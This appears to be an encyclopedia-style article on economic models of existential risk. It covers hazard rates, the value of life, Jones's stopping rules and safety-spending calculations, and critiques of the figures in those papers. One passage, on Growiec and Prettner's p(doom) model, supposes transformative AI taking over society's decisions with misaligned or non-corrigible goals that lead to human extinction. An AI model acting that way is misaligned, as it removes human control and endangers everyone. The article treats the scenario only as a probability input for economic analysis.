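# Economic growth models of existential risk and safety spending

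## Treating catastrophe as a hazard rate

Economic growth models of existential risk describe mathematically a society that grows richer by developing technology that may also cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Economists use the models to work out how much risk faster growth is worth, how much consumption a society should give up for safety, and whether growth makes long-run survival more or less likely. The models represent catastrophe as a hazard rate, δ, the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Technology can raise the hazard rate, and safety spending can lower it.

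The hazard-rate approach came from environmental economics. Cropper (1976), Clarke and Reed (1994) and Tsur and Zemel (1996) modelled catastrophes whose probability depends on a stock under society's control, such as accumulated pollution. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) places today's economic models of AI in that line. Baranzini and Bourguignon (1995) came closer to the present subject by looking for conditions under which the growth path that maximizes expected welfare also minimizes the probability of existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares their result with its own.

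Growth theorists followed about two decades later. The Stanford economist Charles Jones published a model in 2016, and Aschenbrenner (2019) built on it in an earlier paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*. In both models, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. The models also needed a way to price the risk of death, which came from work on the value of life by Rosen (1988), Murphy and Topel (2003) and Hall and Jones (2007), as Jones acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

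In a related literature, Martin and Pindyck, among others, treat catastrophes as proportional cuts in consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that a society would give up the same fraction of its consumption to avoid such a cut whether it was rich or poor, but may give up a larger fraction to avoid extinction as it gets richer. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

### From a yearly hazard to the chance of survival

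Hazards add up over time and probabilities do not. Gan gives a small example. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 a month make a total of 0.12, but the chance that the catastrophe strikes during those months is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because 1 − e^(−0.12) is 0.113. In general, write X(t) for the cumulative risk up to date t, which is the area under the hazard rate's path, and S(t) for the probability of surviving to that date:

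X(t) = ∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds

S(t) = e^(−X(t))

Cumulative risk can therefore exceed one, unlike a probability. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

Even a small constant hazard rate makes survival unlikely over thousands of years. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006–07 study of the economics of climate change, uses a rate of 0.1 percent a year. Over a century, this adds up to 0.1 and leaves a survival probability of about 90 percent. Over a thousand years, it adds up to 1 and leaves 37 percent. Over ten thousand years, roughly the time since farming began, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000.

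This holds for any constant hazard, however small. The probability of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if cumulative risk stays finite over infinite time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that this roughly requires the world to be on track to grow ever safer. The risk must also fall fast enough. The table compares three societies that start with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. In the first, the rate never changes. In the second, it falls in inverse proportion to time, as 0.1/(100 + t), so that it halves in the first century. In the third, it falls exponentially, by 1 percent a year.

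| Years from now | Constant hazard | Hazard falling like 1/t | Hazard falling exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 79% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 63% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 40% | 90% |
| Without end | 0 | 0 | 90% |

In the middle case, the hazard rate goes to zero, but cumulative risk still grows without limit. Each tenfold lengthening of the horizon eventually adds the same 0.23 to the total, which removes another fifth of the remaining chance of survival. If the hazard falls like t raised to the power −κ, cumulative risk is finite for any κ above 1 and infinite otherwise, so a decline like 1/t is the borderline case. With exponential decline, cumulative risk is the starting hazard divided by the rate of decline, here 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

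A society can meet the finite-risk condition and still have poor odds of survival. If the hazard declined exponentially at 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, cumulative risk would be 1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be 37 percent. After a million years, that society would be slightly less likely to have survived than the one whose hazard falls like 1/t, even though the latter is certain to be ruined eventually. The finite-risk condition concerns the limit, so anyone who cares about the next million years also has to calculate the cumulative risk over that period.

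Natural dangers such as asteroids pose a small but permanent hazard, which would make eventual catastrophe certain if the models included it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave this hazard out of cumulative risk, citing an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that it is below one in 870,000 a year. "Survival" in the growth models therefore means that humanity escapes catastrophes of its own making.

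### State risk and transition risk

State risk accrues for as long as a society has a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from developing new technology. *Existential Risk and Growth*, the slides for a conference talk by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), gives an example of each. The knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons creates state risk because somebody may use it in any year that it exists. The example of transition risk is a laboratory at the frontier of virology, where the experiment itself is dangerous.

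In the simplest models, the hazard rate for state risk depends on the level of technology A, and the hazard rate for transition risk depends on how fast A is rising. The two risks accumulate differently over time. Suppose a society faces a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year while it advances from one level of technology to another. Its cumulative risk is 0.05 if the advance takes 50 years and 0.10 if it takes 100. Suppose instead that the advance requires five dangerous experiments, each adding 0.01 to cumulative risk. The total is then 0.05 at either speed, provided that running experiments at the same time is no more dangerous than running them one after another.

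Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice*, according to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* links state risk mostly with nature and step risk mostly with human activity, but the nuclear example shows that this pairing is loose. A single technology can also carry both risks. In Gan's model of an AI company, operating the current system adds state risk each month, and training a stronger one adds transition risk.

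### What the planner wants

A hazard rate gives the odds and is silent on what anyone should pay to improve them. For that, the models bring in a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise expected discounted welfare:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(c(t)) dt

Here c is consumption per person and u(c) is the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from it in a year. The planner multiplies u(c) by the probability S(t) that anyone is alive at time t, and then by a weight that shrinks at the discount rate ρ. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, ρ covers both impatience and the natural risks that nobody can reduce. They set it at 2 percent a year in their simulation. At that rate, welfare a century away counts about 14 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare five centuries away counts for almost nothing.

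A constant hazard rate δ has the same effect in this formula as extra impatience ρ, because e^(−ρt) times e^(−δt) is e^(−(ρ+δ)t). With constant utility and ρ at 2 percent a year, an endless safe future is worth 50 years of today's welfare (1 divided by 0.02). Adding the Stern Review's hazard of 0.1 percent a year lowers this only to 47.6 years, even though it makes eventual catastrophe certain. Removing the hazard would therefore raise the planner's welfare by only 5 percent. A policy that maximizes the planner's welfare may or may not do much for long-run survival.

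### Utility and its ceiling

The usual choice for u(c) is a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. A single number, γ, sets the curvature of utility, meaning how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Doubling consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2 to the power of γ: by 2 when γ is 1, by 4 when γ is 2. Jones writes the functions as

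u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c if γ is 1

The models need the constant ū because they give death a utility of zero. When γ exceeds 1, the term containing c is negative, so without a positive constant any life would be worse than death. The size of ū determines how much living is worth compared with consuming more. Jones measures this by the value of a year of life, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of consumption per person. Jones sets v at 6 for an average American today.

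The next table, based on that starting point and with today's consumption set to 1, shows how utility and the value of life change as consumption rises.

| Curvature γ | u today | u at 10 times today's consumption | u at 100 times | Upper limit of u | v(c) when consumption doubles from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 10.3 | 24 | none | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 10.6 | none | 6.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.99 | 7 | 13 |

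With γ below 1, each doubling of consumption adds more utility than the last, and a year of life becomes worth fewer years of consumption as people get richer. With γ equal to 1, each doubling adds the same 0.69. With γ above 1, utility has an upper limit. When γ is 2, for example, utility is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however large consumption becomes. Even infinite wealth would make this person's year only about 17 percent better than it is now. Meanwhile, the value of life in terms of consumption rises steeply, because an extra year is still worth having but extra consumption adds little utility. Macroeconomists mostly use values of 1 or more, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate.

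The formula gives unacceptable results for poor people. With γ at 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of today's American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure of $40,000 a head. Below that level, the function implies that living is worse than dying. These functions are therefore safer for studying what happens as rich countries get richer, which is how the growth models mostly use them, than for comparing countries.

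### Where the value of life comes from

The 6 in Jones's calibration is based on the value of a statistical life, the figure that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains it in *Mortality Risk Valuation* with an imagined group of 100,000 people. Each would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. It is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

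Jones spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, or about six times consumption per person. Other reasonable inputs change this ratio somewhat. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would lower the ratio to 4.5 with the same $10 million. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, which would raise the ratio back above 6 at that level of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner aim for 4 because they consider all the countries advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology, not only the United States.

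It is disputed whether anyone has observed what people will pay for safety. Government economists have relied on wages to estimate it. If lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, then 1,000 lumberjacks together accept $1 million for one expected death, and the value of a statistical life is $1 million. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) quotes this example from a New York Times article in order to reject it. Following the economist Peter Dorman, the post denies that there is any evidence that workers get higher wages for deadlier jobs. If Dorman is right, the wage-based estimates are unsupported, though surveys that ask people the EPA's kind of question directly are unaffected. The problem extends to the growth models because v is proportional to the value of a statistical life, so halving that value also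 halves v.

The EPA's example concerns a risk of 1 in 100,000. Jones applies the same $10 million figure to a 1 percent risk, which is a thousand times larger, and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, more than a year's average GDP per head. The people in the EPA's example are also paying $100 each for their own survival, so that amount doesn't include the value of the generations who would never be born.

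## How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should keep using a technology that will make it much richer but may kill everyone, assuming it cannot make the technology safer. The article grew out of a November 2023 working paper, which contains the derivations and figures.

### When to stop

In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption per person at a rate g for as long as society runs it, at a hazard rate δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones compresses all of this into a single moment. The growth and the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The planner chooses T to maximise expected welfare:

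EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Here N is the population, and dividing by ρ turns a constant yearly flow into a present value. Running the AI for one more year destroys everything with probability δ, at a cost of δ·u(c) for each person and each future year. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·u′(c)·c. The planner should continue while the gain exceeds the cost and stop when the two are equal:

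g·u′(c)·c = δ·u(c), which rearranges to v(c) = g/δ

N and ρ cancel because they multiply both sides. Greater patience raises the planner's loss from extinction and gain from growth by the same proportion.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. He tries hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent, which he says he made up for illustration. At 1 percent, g/δ is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, so the planner runs the AI until growth has raised that value to 10. With γ equal to 1, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption therefore has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to raise the value from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years. With γ equal to 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. The table adds a row for γ = 1.5, calculated from the same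 rule.

| Curvature γ | Consumption when the planner stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

At a hazard rate of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, whatever the value of γ. For the planner with γ = 1, doubling the hazard cuts the period of use from 40 years to none. The result also depends on the starting value of life. If v is 4.5 today, as consumption of $56,000 per person implies, the same planner would accept the 2 percent hazard for five years.

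Making the technology safer can lead this planner to accept a higher total risk of extinction. With γ at 1, the cumulative hazard by the time the planner stops is δT = 1 − 6δ/g, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−δT). If the annual hazard δ is 1 percent, the cumulative hazard is 0.4, which gives the 33 percent in the table. If δ is 0.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.7, and the chance of extinction rises to 50 percent. As δ approaches zero, the cumulative hazard approaches 1 and the chance of extinction approaches 63 percent, because utility has no ceiling and more growth is always worth having. With γ at 2, the chance of extinction rises from 4 percent when δ is 1 percent to 5 percent when δ is 0.5 percent, then falls to under 3 percent when δ is 0.1 percent.

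People at different incomes would also choose differently. With γ = 2 and a 1 percent hazard, someone with half the average American consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, and someone with twice the average would never start. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) reports Jones's view that poorer countries may be more willing to gamble than rich ones. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Maximising the welfare of an average American would not resolve either disagreement.

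### A one-time gamble

The stopping rule compares AI-driven growth with no growth at all. In his richer model, Jones gives society ordinary growth of 2 percent a year if it refuses the AI. If it accepts, growth rises permanently, but there is a one-time risk D that everyone dies immediately. The planner should accept if (1 − D) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The cutoff is

D* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

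Welfare now includes population growth. People are born at rate b and die at rate m, so the planner discounts future welfare at an effective rate r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, which makes r 2 percent and life expectancy 100 years. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

When γ is 2, ū is 7. Welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. Growth of 10 percent raises it to 341.7, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption starting today would raise welfare to 350, and the planner would then accept a risk of only up to 7.1 percent.

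The next table gives the cutoffs for both kinds of growth, with and without a halving of mortality. The row for γ = 1.5 again comes from the formula.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

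Infinite consumption adds so little because, with γ at 2, an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of utility. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would provide half of the remaining unit, in present value, so infinite consumption adds only the other half, or 7.1 percent of the maximum. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing and prefers γ above 1 partly for that reason.

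In slides from July 2025, Jones describes the 2024 article as finding a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The working paper's cutoff for γ = 3 fits that description, but its cutoff for γ = 2 is higher, at 4.9 percent, and the formula also gives 4.9.

### Longer lives as the prize

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it halved mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would double to 200 years and the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Nearly all of that 29 percent comes from the extra years of life, since halving mortality without faster growth would give a cutoff of 26 percent.

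The ceiling on utility limits the gains from extra consumption, but not the gains from extra years of life. Jones writes that mortality reductions and existential risk are "in the same units". Lower mortality cuts the discount rate r from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the discounted number of life-years from 50 to 66.7. A 75 percent chance of 66.7 life-years is worth the same as a certain 50, so the planner would accept an existential risk of about 25 percent for the longer lives alone.

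Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. He counts only people alive today and, in his simplest model, doesn't discount the future. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everybody's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If D is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises expected lifespan when (1 − D) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be one in three.

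Discounting accounts for much of the difference between 97 percent and Jones's figures. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, even abolishing death would raise the cutoff only to 53 percent, because the planner would still discount the future at 1 percent a year.

Without mortality gains, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. The cutoff approaches zero as r does, because extinction would destroy an unlimited future, while abundance would improve it only by a limited amount.

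With halved mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. The effective discount rate is now 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, which gives 182 discounted life-years without AI and 2,000 with it. A planner who weights each total by its probability will therefore accept a high risk for a chance at 2,000.

That 91 percent depends on the model's assumption of a constant birth rate. Cutting mortality by half a percentage point then makes the population grow half a point faster forever. After a thousand years, it would be about 150 times larger than it would have been without the AI, so most of the benefit is additional people. Jones argues that this isn't essential and gives another example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of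 up to 50 percent. That is still a high tolerance, but much of the effect of low discounting is gone.

### Danger that arrives later

Jones treats the danger as a gamble that is over once humanity has survived it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider dangers that may also come later. They start from transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It may or may not arrive, and it may or may not take over the main decisions in society. If it takes over, its goals may be misaligned with human flourishing, in which case people die at once. Even an AI with good goals may not be corrigible, meaning that it can't adjust them when circumstances change, and then extinction comes later. Writing p₁ to p₄ for the probabilities of arrival, takeover, misalignment and non-corrigibility, they get

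p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, the total is 19 percent. The paper examines how much risk a planner would tolerate rather than forecasting the true figure.

The model assumes that a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In the central case, growth is 30 percent a year after a takeover and 1.75 percent without one, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the AI only when the delay is at least 196 years. The two limits are nearly equivalent because, at a 3 percent discount rate, the years after year 196 carry 0.28 percent of the total weight.

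The highest acceptable probability of non-corrigible AI that kills everyone after 50 years is 1.2 percent, given a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard rate that rises with consumption. If it rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in effect never accepts. If it levels off, the planner accepts only when the eventual hazard rate is below about 0.009 percent a year.

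Their comparison makes takeover look better than it should. They describe powerful AI that leaves people in charge as also speeding up growth, although by less than a takeover would. But their welfare calculation assumes the historical growth rate of 1.75 percent in every world without a takeover. Assuming faster growth in some of those worlds would lower the risk worth taking.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to replace the risky AI with a perfectly safe one. They do this only for γ = 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to remove certain extinction in 100 years.

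These payments are less painful than they sound because they come out of consumption that grows by 30 percent a year. A society that gave up 87.5 percent of its consumption would regain its starting level in about seven years. The payments are also a maximum price for complete safety, which differs from the amount worth spending when nobody knows how much safety the money will buy.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They argue that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption to remove the risk even on the low estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01 percent. Their calculation assumes that a takeover has already happened, and then gives misalignment and non-corrigibility a 1 percent chance each. In the scenario they match to LeCun's estimate, a takeover has only a 0.5 percent chance,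 so the planner in the calculation is paying to remove a risk about 200 times larger than LeCun's.

### How much a life is worth losing

The central cases of the two papers seem to disagree badly. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 10 percent at γ = 1.5, while Growiec and Prettner get 0.28 percent. The gap comes from how the two papers set the utility of death. Differences in growth and discounting can't explain it, because Growiec and Prettner's 30 percent growth should make the gamble more attractive.

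Both papers set the utility of death at zero. This choice alone doesn't affect any decision, because adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome, including death, changes nothing. Decisions do depend on how much higher the utility of life today is than that of death. Jones sets this difference using the price people put on small risks of dying, which gives v = 6. Growiec and Prettner instead choose a level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. They describe it as a minimum subsistence level, but their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times higher. If average consumption today is $40,000 a year, their subsistence level is less than a dollar a year.

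When γ is above 1, that choice makes life today almost infinitely valuable. The next table shows the planner's limits at 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. The value of a year of life follows from the utility function and today's implied consumption. The last column shows the acceptable immediate risk when v is set to 6 instead.

| Curvature γ | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Implied value of a year of life, v | Highest acceptable immediate risk if v = 6 |
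|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | anything below 100% | 3 | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million. Jones's figure assumes $250,000, or about 6 years of consumption, and using that value instead raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner cite heads of leading AI companies who estimate the risk at roughly 10 to 25 percent. Their planner would reject a gamble at any of those odds, but with the lower value of life it would accept some of them.

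The lower value of life isn't obviously right either, because it again implies that poor people's lives are worse than death, in this case for anyone consuming less than $2,500 a year. The standard utility function can't give plausible values for both rich and poor people, because once γ is set, the value of life today determines the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living.

Curvature has a large effect even when v stays at 6. Moving γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 59 to 8 percent in the last column, and from about 35 to 4.9 percent in Jones's version. But the table also shows that much of Growiec and Prettner's extreme caution at higher γ comes from the value of life, which rises from 11 to 47,000 over the same range. They claim their results are robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but they never vary the value of life independently of γ.

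### Extinction and ordinary deaths

Both planners also treat a 10 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges in the working paper that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this view could lower the cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows when the risk of individual death and the risk of human extinction affect discounting differently. A selfish person discounts the future by the chance of dying, whether they would die alone or with everybody else. A family that cares about its descendants discounts the future at the extinction hazard plus the death rate minus the birth rate, because births can replace members who die individually but can't make up for extinction. When births exactly offset deaths, only the extinction hazard remains.

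Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest that a higher discount rate could represent a society's extra aversion to extinction, but their own results show why that doesn't work. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent in their central case brings the earliest acceptable date of extinction forward from 613 years to 118, so the adjustment would make a society that is especially averse to extinction more willing to accept it early.

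The distinction matters most for AI that extends life. In Jones's model, lower mortality helps by reducing r, which happens only if births don't also fall. If people respond to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population follows the same path as before, the planner sees the same number of people alive in every future year, with the same consumption, and gains nothing from their longer lives. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk then falls from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent. A planner who cares only about the people alive today would still count their extra years in full, as Bostrom does, but would give no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent.

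## How much to spend against a single period of danger

The planners in the last section could only accept a risky technology or refuse it. In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming in any case and asks how much a society should spend to make it safer. His model has one dangerous period, five to twenty years long, with a one-time risk D of extinction at the end. People can lower D by giving up consumption during that period. If they survive, the danger is over and they never need to spend on safety again.

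### The condition for optimal spending

An average person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, so that c = y − x. Let V be the welfare that this person can expect from life after the danger, discounted to today. The planner chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − D(x)) · V

One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in welfare today and lowers the risk of losing V. At the best level of spending, the cost and the benefit are equal:

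u′(c) = −D′(x) · V

The minus sign is there because D falls as x rises. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c)·c gives a version that is easier to interpret. If s is the share of income that goes to safety,

s/(1 − s) = η · D · V/(u′(c)·c)

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal effectiveness (η) times risk (D) times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the value of a person's whole remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

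Jones tries this with figures that he considers low. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. He takes a risk of 1 percent over two decades and an effectiveness of 0.01, which gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a draft from January 2025, Jones called spending 1.8 percent of GDP "likely optimal". By March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

The 0.01 is a pessimistic guess. It implies that doubling safety spending would lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.993 percent. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed put two question marks over the figure in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Multiplying the condition by x also causes a problem. When a society spends nothing, its effectiveness is zero by this definition, so both sides are zero and the condition holds however great the danger. To find the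 right amount, the planner needs to know how the risk responds to every level of spending, including the first dollar.

### Jones's results

In the full model, the risk starts at 1 percent and falls toward 0.5 percent as spending rises, because Jones assumes that spending can remove only half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part and leave a risk of 0.75 percent. Curvature γ is 2 and the discount rate is 1 percent a year. The dangerous period lasts ten years, after which an average 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption.

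With these inputs, the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, and the risk falls to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the optimal share is 8.3 percent. The planner spends more per year when the period of danger is shorter, with an optimal share of 16.9 percent if the danger comes after five years and 10.2 percent if it comes after twenty.

None of these planners gives any weight to future people. Jones also models what he calls modest altruism, in which the planner counts one future generation as large as today's population. He values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, because a newborn has more years ahead than a 40-year-old. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

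Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. He varied the effectiveness of spending just as widely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Including one future generation raised the average to 18.4 percent. With initial risks of up to 10 percent and no future generation, the average was 20.7 percent.

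In each run, the planner knows the true values of the inputs and picks the best level of spending for them. A real government has to pick a level without knowing those values, and its best choice needn't equal the average of the planners' choices across the 10 million runs. The simulations are therefore better for showing which inputs matter than for setting a budget.

These figures come from the March 2025 working paper, and Jones repeated them in slides that August. The published book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), makes the same main claim in its abstract, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. The one notable change is that the danger may now come over the next "decade or two" rather than the next decade.

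### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The spending shares are too high because Jones counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. A society that spends 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years spends 1.58 years' GDP in total, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. But people also give up 15.8 percent of their consumption in each of those ten years. The value of life should therefore be expressed as a multiple of ten years' consumption, which makes it about 12 instead of the 120 Jones uses.

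A calculation in dollars gives the same answer. At $56,000 a year, giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. That is roughly $27 million per death averted, compared with the model's value of $7.5 million per life. Even the first dollar of safety spending averts deaths at a cost of about $16 million each.

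The less formal argument at the start of the paper doesn't have this problem. In it, Jones takes the $100,000 that each person would pay to escape a 1 percent risk and spreads it over two decades. This gives about 5 percent of GDP a year, the most it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk. If money can remove only half of the risk, and people are ten years older when the risk arrives, the same reasoning over one decade gives at most about 6 percent a year, far below the model's 15.8 percent.

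The next table compares Jones's results with those from the same equation when the cost is counted in every year. The first figure in the 5 percent row is also calculated from his equation.

| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP per year | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, ten years | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Danger after 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
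| Danger after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |

With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's spending figure of 15.8 percent is therefore right for a risk of 10 percent, and his 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. If the risk is below about 2.4 percent, a planner who cares only about people alive today spends nothing. A rough calculation suggests that, across the ranges in Jones's simulations, some spending would be justified in about 15 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent in his version. If the risk could be as high as 10 percent, that share would be about half.

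This undermines the paper's claim that self-interest alone justifies heavy spending on a 1 percent risk, at least if safety spending is as effective as Jones assumes. A higher risk or concern for future people can still justify heavy spending. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and either figure would justify large sums. Jones treats concern for future people as optional, but in the corrected baseline, including it raises optimal spending from zero to 4.9 percent of GDP.

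Smaller budgets are easier to defend. In his August slides, Jones concludes that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $2,900. At $7.5 million per life, it would be worth paying if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.04 percentage points. A curve calibrated to the effect of spending a whole year's GDP is a poor guide to whether the first $100 billion would achieve that.

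### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mainly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He suggests that a similar effort might be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

He writes that the comparison has many limitations, that the pandemic was short, and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) implied that Americans would have given up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid altogether, based on an early estimate that it would kill 0.44 percent of them.

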